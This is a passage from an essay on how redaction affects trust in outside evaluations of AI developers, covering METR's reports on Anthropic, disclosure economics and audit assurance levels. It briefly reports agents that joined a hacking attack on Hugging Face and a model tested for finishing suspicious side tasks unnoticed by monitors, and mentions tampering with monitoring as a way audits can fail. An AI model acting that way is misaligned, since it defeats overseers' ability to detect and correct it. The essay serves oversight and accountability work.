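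Each company could also leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. All four stayed, but if one had left, METR could truthfully have included the same redaction statement in a report on the other three.

The investigators of the Hugging Face hacking incident dealt with a single company, OpenAI, which could redact almost anything non-public. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked with OpenAI to find wording that described each removal. Their redaction statement therefore means, fairly precisely, that the two sides agreed how to describe everything important that OpenAI removed.

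The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Where they weren't sure what an agent had meant, they added angle brackets. This lets readers tell an agent's own words from the investigators' version of them, which matters in a study of why agents joined an attack because a paraphrase can easily make a confused motive sound clear.

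The statement covers missing information but not changes of tone. Wijk and colleagues also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stand by their substantive claims, and feedback can improve a report. But METR had said that redaction did not affect the tone of the GPT-5 report, and readers would be wrong to assume the same of this one.

A redaction statement can also show that a report lacks important evidence. In November 2026, one disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's research. How much readers should trust such a statement depends on who wrote it and what the writer had seen.

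### How redaction goes wrong

Unmarked removals do the most damage to trust, because once readers learn of one, they have reason to suspect every paragraph. But even if a developer marks every removal, it can still leave a sensitive fact out of the draft. In its March 2026 review, METR noted that Anthropic had privately told it things that were not in the report, and that it had not assessed whether each omission was appropriate. METR took the same position on Anthropic's February report on automated research, which relied on private evidence but had no redactions for METR to judge. It would help if reviewers considered everything they had seen, including private messages, and told readers whether any of it belonged in the public version.

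A reason can also be too broad to test. Wijk and colleagues give intellectual property as the reason for several removals. They removed a figure related to the length of the agents' transcripts, which the report describes only as "extremely long", and part of a name that an agent chose for itself, which appears as "PHASEONE[big]". With the placeholder, readers can still tell this agent from the others, but they can't judge why part of a nickname would be valuable to a competitor. The name might, for example, reveal something about how OpenAI runs its models. A label such as "could reveal a technical setting" would at least give readers something to assess. Anthropic's mislabelled passage shows that a developer can get the category wrong even when it knows that a reviewer will check.

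Redaction can leave a sentence that is true but misleading. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model refused 96% of dangerous requests in short conversations but only 40% in long coding sessions. The developer removes everything after "requests" because the rest would tell attackers what to try. Readers then see "The model refused 96% of dangerous requests," and a redaction mark at the end would hardly suggest to them that the rate was much lower in another setting. A safer version would be "The model refused 96% of dangerous requests in one setting and far fewer in another, which we have withheld." If even that reveals too much, the evaluator should remove the 96% as well.

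Something similar happened with the Opus 4.6 report, though through an omission rather than a redaction. Anthropic reported that the model was significantly better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR published this correction. The mistake made the model look more dangerous than it probably was, so Anthropic had no obvious motive to hide it. Still, anyone who read only the company's report would have had the wrong impression. METR also became slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

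Finally, the remaining text can reveal what the developer removed. A black box drawn over words in a PDF may leave the words underneath for anyone to copy. Readers may be able to work out a number missing from a table if the total is still there. They may also be able to combine details from different pages. In the pilot report, Anthropic removed some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Elsewhere, it gives examples of changes that could put a new model outside the report's conclusions, such as fine-tuning with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes (rounds of practice from which a model learns) as the previous model. It also argues that Opus 4.1 met none of these conditions. A competitor can therefore infer that Opus 4.1 probably had fewer than five times as many episodes as Opus 4. Anthropic may well have been happy to reveal that much, but another developer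 could reveal a more sensitive secret by accident.

The people who made the removals will find it hard to notice either of these last two problems because they know what the full text says. The colleague who checks the public version for accidental clues could also write down what the evaluator seems to have found. If that account is wrong, the passage should be rewritten.

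## A case in which most of the key evidence was redacted

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic removed a few technical details, and METR thought hardly any of them mattered. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the best evidence for this is information a developer would most want to keep from its rivals. Anthropic removed most of this evidence from the report METR published on November 5.

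### The terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We must pace the frontier*. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic also committed to stronger outside assessment. As described earlier, Amodei had also proposed letting developers redact only listed categories of information.

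METR set out its approach on October 14. The next day Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six employees received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, written for a Japanese news site, 春夏冬 (2026) reported that their access was close to that of Anthropic's risk team and that Anthropic could not veto publication.

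METR's November report described a wider redaction right than the October accounts did. Anthropic could remove "any non-public information", although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. METR could also tell readers whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR had begun the study on August 12 and had only two weeks left when Anthropic made its announcement, so the study may have run under older terms, which would explain the difference.

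A list of categories might not have saved much of the evidence. Anthropic's reason for the removals, that the information could accelerate other developers, fits easily under "commercially sensitive". But with a list, METR could at least have objected that a particular item didn't fit any category, whereas the wider right covered every unpublished fact.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study, which ended on October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

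Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR worked from records and conversations. Brinsa notes that it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so even the full report depends heavily on Anthropic's measurements.

One of the most useful facts METR got was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders normally date a model by its public release, but unreleased models have no such date. With the internal dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

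One researcher said in an interview that trying an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so staff skipped some experiments, but that with AI's help they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait a long time for a training run to finish, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

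### The estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The restriction to well-specified tasks is important because much of research is deciding what to try next, which is harder to grade than a coding problem.

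The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look firmer than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test questions. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

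The baseline may also be too low, if Anthropic was going through a slow patch before late 2025. To take invented numbers, suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the company's normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio drops to about 1.5.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

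The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. In Mowshowitz's view, the internal models on METR's chart rule out the alternative explanation, a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models with no change in the underlying rate. He writes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that explanation. The internal models also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

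METR then had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

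### What Anthropic removed

METR opens the November report by warning that most of the best evidence is missing, whereas it opened its earlier *Frontier Risk Report* by assuring readers that, except where noted, nothing else important was missing. A later table in the November report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions is either covered by that table or described at the relevant point in the text. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

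The gaps affect METR's conclusions unequally. The table below draws on the published report and on what its readers noticed was missing.

| Conclusion | What readers could examine | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The AECI trend, including unreleased models, and how it changes under other assumptions | A wide range of other evidence for acceleration |
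| AI is responsible for most of this | Remarks from interviews, the Slack polls and METR's estimate of about 80% | Much or all of the reasoning behind the estimate |
| METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up | The conclusion | The analysis of the various bottlenecks |

The first conclusion is the least affected by the redactions. A sceptic can examine the AECI trend, dispute the baseline and arrive at a lower number, and Mowshowitz accepts that the public information alone could suggest a slower speed-up. He reads METR as implying that AECI is only the part of the case it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. The full case may well be stronger, but readers can't check that.

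Far more of the evidence for the second conclusion was redacted. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up "have been redacted". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, so METR's secrecy rules left her relying on her colleagues' judgment, much as other readers do. Brinsa says, less strongly, that outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations. The public evidence would not make anyone 80% confident, since one researcher credited AI, another credited hiring, and the polls concern personal productivity.

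What happens next depends heavily on the cause of the speed-up. If Anthropic sped up mainly because it hired well, the effect should level off when hiring does, but if AI is the cause, each better model may help produce the next one sooner. The bottleneck analysis matters to this forecast because a shortage of computing power for experiments, for example, could prevent that feedback loop.

Anthropic's reason for the removals is plausible for at least some of this material. METR saw how much computing power went into different stages of training, and a rival could copy that allocation. It is less plausible that every useful description would have been dangerous. In the pilot, METR had suggested replacing a sensitive estimate with a summary. Here Anthropic might have allowed a sentence such as this invented one, "three of the five internal measures we examined also showed a clear acceleration",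 which would have helped readers without teaching a competitor much. Perhaps METR proposed similar wording and Anthropic refused it.

### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published its review of what Anthropic had said about automated research in its August 2026 risk report. In the spring, METR (2026) had reviewed the equivalent section of the February report, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research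 well before it could do all of the work.

By August Anthropic was discussing that. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises the public version, in which Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems. Anthropic also said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

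Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

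The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters here because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at two. If the best estimate is 1.97 and such estimates typically miss by about 0.2 in either direction, the true figure would be above two about 44% of the time. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance somewhat, but someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have guessed that the chance was small.

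Anthropic can fairly say that the public sentence matched its central estimate, but commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving out its doubt. Rivals already knew from the public version that Anthropic's research had become much faster, and adding "we may have passed two" would not have shown them how to catch up.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned this nearly four months after July 15. If Anthropic was really moving at twice its old pace, in that time it made as much progress as used to take more than seven months. Brinsa regards this delay as a large part of the problem, because oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its public disclosure.

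The threshold has two parts, according to Cotra's summary of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing research rather than more computing power or some other input. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met the threshold. The second part depends on METR's judgment, and most of the evidence for that judgment was redacted. However, "plausible" is a weak requirement, and METR's 80% figure would meet it even if it were quite far off.

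Anthropic had told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say that its current models had shown the effect. So whether the threshold applied was settled within a week of METR's report, but how much AI had already contributed was still an open question.

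### A conclusion without most of its evidence

A sympathetic reader can point out that METR learned something important and was able to report it. Without the study, the public would have had only Anthropic's August statement and a chart of released models. The public now also has an outside estimate of the pace, some data on models that Anthropic never released, a correction to the August report and a clear warning about what is missing. Anthropic was not obliged to allow any of this, and Mowshowitz credits the company for it.

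Another reason to take the result seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Evaluators who get a figure they didn't expect are less likely to have read their own opinion into ambiguous data.

Outsiders could also use the published figure straight away. Cotra worked out what a doubling in the rate of progress would mean for the researchers. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the extra speed. If the two contributed equally before, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

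Better algorithms take both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times because researchers make the easy discoveries first. That is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, although both numbers are extremely rough.

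The same calculation shows how much the missing evidence might matter. If algorithms and computing power contributed equally and AI caused the whole speed-up, METR's lower figure of 1.3 would imply about 2.6 times the labour, and its upper figure of 3 would imply 25 times. A company at one end of that range would be very different from one at the other, and readers cannot narrow the range themselves.

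The main complaint on the other side is that most of the key evidence was redacted. METR admitted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Two honest and competent evaluators might reach different answers from such evidence, and METR's own team was not unanimous. Little would be lost if the redacted evidence were a single clear measurement that an honest evaluator could report. The report therefore falls short of Cotra's standard, discussed earlier, that readers should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. METR accepts that the redactions leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

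Trust in METR's judgment also depends on its independence, and one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The finding may not have been bad news for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Some investors would welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast as before. None of this suggests that METR slanted the result, but the finding can't be treated as an admission against Anthropic's interest.

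The grateful reader seems to be right about the pace of progress, since the public got a real, though incomplete, case for it. On the role of AI, the report gave the public an expert opinion from people who had seen more than any other outsiders. That opinion deserves considerable weight, but it would be a mistake to quote the 80% figure as though METR had published a measurement.

### Anthropic's reply and the requests for the full text

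Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes his post from an Associated Press report: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." McCandlish accepted that outsiders would find the work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. METR recorded this rationale without endorsing it, whereas in the pilot it had said publicly whether it agreed with the reasons for each kind of removal.

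The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. Mowshowitz backed the idea and added that Congress should ask for everything else the company and Amodei know on the subject. Anthropic can refuse an ordinary request, but a subpoena would legally oblige it to respond.

Byrne's committee in the House of Commons started with a polite request. On November 27, it gave Anthropic a week to hand over the full text or explain each redaction separately, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. White (2026) did neither in the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and gives one reason, commercial sensitivity, for all of the removals. This was a missed opportunity, because Anthropic had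 explained its removals one at a time in its report on Opus 4.6 and could have done so here without revealing any secrets to the committee.

In his reply, Byrne (2026) cited Anthropic's agreement with METR and argued that if the company itself considers the findings serious, a committee that has to judge the risks to the country needs to see the evidence. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. That criticism is a little unfair if helping rivals go faster is itself dangerous, but a confidential copy would create that danger only if it leaked. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

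White also mentions in the letter that Amodei had just proposed principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. To enforce such a limit, a government would have to measure how fast a company was progressing and how much of that speed came from AI, which would require roughly the evidence that Anthropic had just declined to show Parliament.

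## Judging a report when part of the evidence is missing

Byrne's committee could at least ask Anthropic for the full text. Most readers of a redacted report have only the public version and must decide how much of it to believe. Economists have spent decades studying a similar problem, in which sellers know things that buyers don't and can choose what to reveal.

### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may not lie about it, but may leave the label blank. Grossman argues that a sensible buyer should assume an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should read "at least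 six" as exactly six. A seller who understands this gains nothing by being vague, and so prints the true number. Milgrom (1979), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise concludes that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the logic with the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will guess that the others average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing their grades, which lowers the average of the remaining students to 2.45. This continues until only the students with the lowest grades have no reason to reveal theirs.

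Economists call this unravelling. It requires that disclosure costs nothing, that readers can trust or check what the seller discloses, and that they know the seller has the information. Some omissions from system cards come close to meeting these conditions. For example, a developer that reports a 98% refusal rate without the number of prompts could add that number in three words, so readers may reasonably suspect it was small.

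### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something, for instance because rivals can use the information. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) reviews that result and the research that followed.

In a simple model, the quality of a developer's safety work lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows this quality and wants readers to rate it highly. If it publishes, readers learn the true quality, but the developer loses an amount *c*, measured in the same units. If it stays silent, readers assume its work is of average quality for silent developers.

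Let *T* be the quality at which a developer would be equally happy to publish or stay silent. Developers below *T* stay silent, so readers guess that a silent developer's quality is *T*/2. A developer at *T* gets *T* − *c* by publishing and *T*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *T* = 2*c*. As long as *c* is below 0.5, developers with quality below 2*c* stay silent and the rest publish.

| Cost of disclosure | What developers withhold | Share that stay silent | Readers' best guess about a silent developer |
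|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, except perhaps the very worst | Almost none | 0 |
| 0.1 | Everything below 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Everything below 0.6 | 60% | 0.3 |

A developer with a quality of 0.5 publishes when the cost of publishing is 0.1, because the 0.4 it has left is better than the 0.1 that readers would assume if it stayed silent. When the cost is 0.3, it stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 0.2 and readers would assume 0.3 if it didn't publish. Silence at the higher cost is still a sign of below-average quality, but a reader who assumed the worst would be unfair to many decent developers.

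Developers therefore have a reason to exaggerate the cost of publishing. Suppose the true cost is 0.1 but a developer persuades readers that it is 0.3. Readers then rate a silent developer at 0.3, so the developer publishes only if its quality is above 0.4. It can hide results between 0.2 and 0.4 that it would otherwise have published. Exaggerating is harder when an outsider has read the missing text and can say whether the stated reason for withholding it is genuine, as METR did for Anthropic's pilot report.

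The model assumes that disclosure costs every developer the same, an assumption that Smith notes people often criticise. With biological hazards, disclosure probably does the most harm when the result is worst, so heavy redaction for public safety may be a sign of an alarming result even when it is justified. Redaction for commercial secrecy is harder to interpret, since a developer with an unusually good training method has the most to lose by describing it. Verrecchia warns that results in this field are "highly sensitive to specific modeling assumptions", so the table is a guide to how readers should reason, and its numbers do not measure any real company.

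A developer can also withhold a poor result when disclosure itself would do no harm, if readers don't know whether it has a result to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers this kind of explanation for why managers withhold information that would not help a rival. With the same 0-to-1 scale and a one in five chance that the developer never ran the test, the formula in Smith's lecture implies that a developer that did run it can hide any result below about 0.31, because readers can't tell it from a developer with no result. A public list of the tests a developer has run, even without the scores, would remove this uncertainty.

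Developers may not volunteer such a list. Smith points out that in Verrecchia's model, disclosure doesn't raise a firm's average rating, because readers guess correctly on average, but the firm still pays the cost of disclosing. A firm that doesn't yet know its results would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing them. The public would usually prefer a commitment to disclose, which is a good argument for setting publication terms by contract or law before anyone has seen a score.

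### What people and markets make of silence

Real readers seem less suspicious than these models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more when the guess was high. Revealing the number was free and lying was impossible, so in theory only players with the lowest number should have stayed silent. Participants played 45 rounds, in both roles and with changing partners, but they kept withholding the number too often and guessing too high when told nothing.

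Jin and colleagues found that telling guessers the average of the numbers other players had revealed made no difference. When they instead told guessers how often players had revealed each number, the guesses improved and players disclosed more. Readers of AI reports can see how favourable the published results are, but they rarely know how often developers publish unfavourable ones.

According to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to disclose important new contracts within four days. A company may redact information if disclosing it would cause competitive harm and it is immaterial to investors. In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022), Thompson, Urcan and Yoon call these conditions "inherently contradictory", since a fact that would help a rival will often interest an investor too. AI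 developers make similar claims when they say a figure is too valuable to show competitors but doesn't matter to a judgment about risk.

Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that traders became more cautious when companies redacted their contracts. Dealers sell shares for more than they pay for them, partly to protect themselves against better-informed traders. That part of the gap grew, and investors traded less. Companies were more likely to redact if they faced strong competition, which suggests that they were protecting real secrets. But they were also more likely to redact if they were losing money, and less likely if they were issuing long-term debt and needed lenders to trust them.

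Some companies seem to use redaction to hide bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* describes a study by the accounting professors Bao, Kim and Su, who treated unusually heavy betting against a company's shares as a sign that its managers probably knew something bad. Companies facing such bets asked to redact more in the following quarter, and these requests tended to precede poor results. Requests made when few people were betting against a company tended to precede good results, as one would expect if the company was protecting something valuable.

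Both kinds of redaction look the same on the page, so the study had to use outside information to tell them apart. Readers of AI reports can also use outside information. If users keep reporting that a released model's safeguards fail, a redaction in the chapter on safeguards deserves more suspicion. A change in what a developer publishes is also informative, such as withholding a figure that it published for its last three models.

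Companies appear to redact less when someone independent checks their redactions. Until April 2019, they needed the SEC's advance approval to redact a contract. Thompson and colleagues found that companies redacted more often after that requirement ended, though other things may also have changed in 2019. The study also found that insiders traded more heavily after redacted filings, and that share prices were slower to reflect news after redacted filings than after complete ones. The rule change did not worsen this delay.

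Redaction can also distort later research. Saavedra (2023), in *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, found that a widely used loan database rarely includes fees that companies had redacted, so studies that rely on it may misjudge the cost of borrowing. Test scores compiled from system cards could mislead researchers in the same way if developers tend to withhold unfavorable scores.

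### What a redaction statement is worth

Readers should worry less when an evaluator states that nothing important is missing, and they can use Bayes' rule to work out how much less. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured how often such statements are wrong.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a redaction hides something decisive, meaning something that would change a careful reader's conclusion. If it hides nothing decisive, the evaluator says "nothing material" 95% of the time. If it does hide something decisive, the evaluator still says so 20% of the time, through error, a narrow idea of what counts as material, or reluctance to upset the developer. Out of 100 such reports:

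| | Nothing decisive hidden | Something decisive hidden | Chance that something decisive is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator says "nothing material" | 76 | 4 | 4 in 80, or 5% |
| Evaluator makes no such statement | 4 | 16 | 16 in 20, or 80% |

The statement therefore lowers the chance from 20% to 5%, but one such report in 20 would still mislead its readers.

Now suppose that the evaluator badly wants the developer to invite it back, and this pressure raises the 20% error rate to 60%. Of the 20 reports that hide something decisive, 12 now carry the reassuring statement. The chance that a report with the statement hides something decisive is now 12 in 88, or about 14%, so the same wording is much weaker evidence than before. An evaluator's funding and future access therefore matter even to a reader who is sure that nobody told an outright lie.

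The starting estimate matters just as much. If a developer has removed most of the important evidence, a reader might start with a 50% chance that something decisive is missing. The same statement would then lower that chance to about 17% without the added pressure, or 39% with it.

If the first statement has lowered the chance to 5%, and a second evaluator with the same error rates reads the full text and agrees, the chance falls to about 1%. This assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. Two organisations that rely on the same developer for access, or that both accept its explanation of a figure they cannot check, may make the same mistake.

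The 80% in the table applies only if the evaluator was free to make a statement and normally would have. If its contract forbids any comment on redactions, readers learn nothing from the lack of a statement, and the chance stays at 20%. If half of all evaluators have such contracts and readers don't know which, the chance when a statement is missing is 30%. When an evaluator publishes its terms, as Transluce did for its work at OpenAI, readers can interpret its silence.

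### Reports that never appear

A redaction at least appears in a report that people can read. An exit clause can remove the whole report.

If evaluators complete ten assessments, four of them unfavourable, and developers block three of those four, readers see seven reports, only one of them unfavourable. The true rate of unfavourable results is 40%, but the published rate is about 14%. The overall picture would be wrong even if every published report were accurate and unredacted.

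Readers can partly correct for this if they know that ten assessments took place. They can then see that three reports are missing, so between one and four assessments were unfavourable. Four is the best guess, because developers have little reason to block good news. If developers can withdraw without anyone being told, readers won't know that the three reports are missing.

Developers may also block some favourable reports because they contain many secrets. If they blocked one such report and three unfavourable ones, a reader who assumed every missing report was unfavourable would be right 75% of the time. A missing report would therefore still be a strong reason for suspicion.

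Each year, an evaluator could help readers without identifying anyone by publishing how many assessments it had finished, how many were unfavourable and how many of each kind had been made public. This is close to the information that improved people's guesses in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. An evaluator with only two or three clients might reveal too much this way, so it would have to combine its figures with those of other evaluators.

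### How much the evaluator could have found

A redaction statement covers only what the evaluator saw, which may have been too little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that limited access leads to false negatives, in which tests miss a model's dangerous ability.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability, and there are two tests for it, neither of which ever raises a false alarm. If the model has the ability, a short test would find it half the time, and a longer test with better access would find it 90% of the time. If the short test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is still about 18%. If the longer test finds nothing, it is about 4%. An evaluator could truthfully write "we found no evidence of this ability" in either case.

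*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence readers should have in an outside check. At higher levels, the evaluator accepts less without verification and examines more of the company.

| Level | Typical time | Access | What the evaluator could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, its reasoning, the ability to switch filters off, and a little internal information | Abilities that are hard to bring out, systems the company didn't mention, and any deliberate concealment |
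| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, records of computing power, full safety documents and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models and their internals, training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
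| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, an evaluator might report that in three weeks it found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it might report that it repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough to check an agreement between rival governments.

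Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable when they wrote, and recommended it as a minimum for the most capable models generally. They wanted the leading companies to reach level 2 soon and thought this might be practical by mid-2026. They guessed that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began quickly. They roughly estimated that a level 1 assessment would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year.

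Much of the difference between levels comes from what the paper calls abstraction errors, where an evaluator is right about what it examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, an evaluator might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled, but the company's staff might use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Readers would learn very little about that other model from a level 1 report on the chatbot.

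Real assessments don't always fit one level. In its study of Anthropic's research, METR had access to the internal records and interviews included in level 2 but didn't test the unreleased models. The levels also describe only what the evaluator sees, so even a level 3 report could be published with nearly everything redacted.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every report state its assurance level and what the evaluator excluded and why, including any access the company refused. If the public gets only a company's summary, the evaluator should confirm that the summary is fair. The paper says that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, evaluators should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This is Grossman's argument about blank labels, but it allows for Verrecchia's costs because a company with a good reason for refusing can explain it.

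Even a well-founded conclusion can go out of date, because a changed filter or a new tool can make a model more dangerous even if the model itself stays the same. The paper therefore proposes that conclusions lapse when the conditions they were based on change.

### Questions for the reader

A reader can get a fair idea of how much to trust a redacted report by asking these questions:

1. Who could remove text, and could the same people have stopped the report from appearing?
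2. Has anyone independent read the full version and said whether the missing parts matter? Was that person free to say that they do?
3. Which conclusion would change if the missing evidence were unfavourable? If none would, the redaction probably doesn't matter much.
4. Would publishing the missing fact really help an attacker or a rival, and could a range or a summary have replaced it?
5. Has the developer published the same kind of information before, when the results were better?
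6. What did the evaluator check itself, and what did it accept from the developer?
7. Did the evaluator have enough time and access to find the problem it says it didn't find?
8. How many similar assessments took place, and how many led to a published report?
9. Is the model that people use today the one that the evaluator tested, with the same safeguards?
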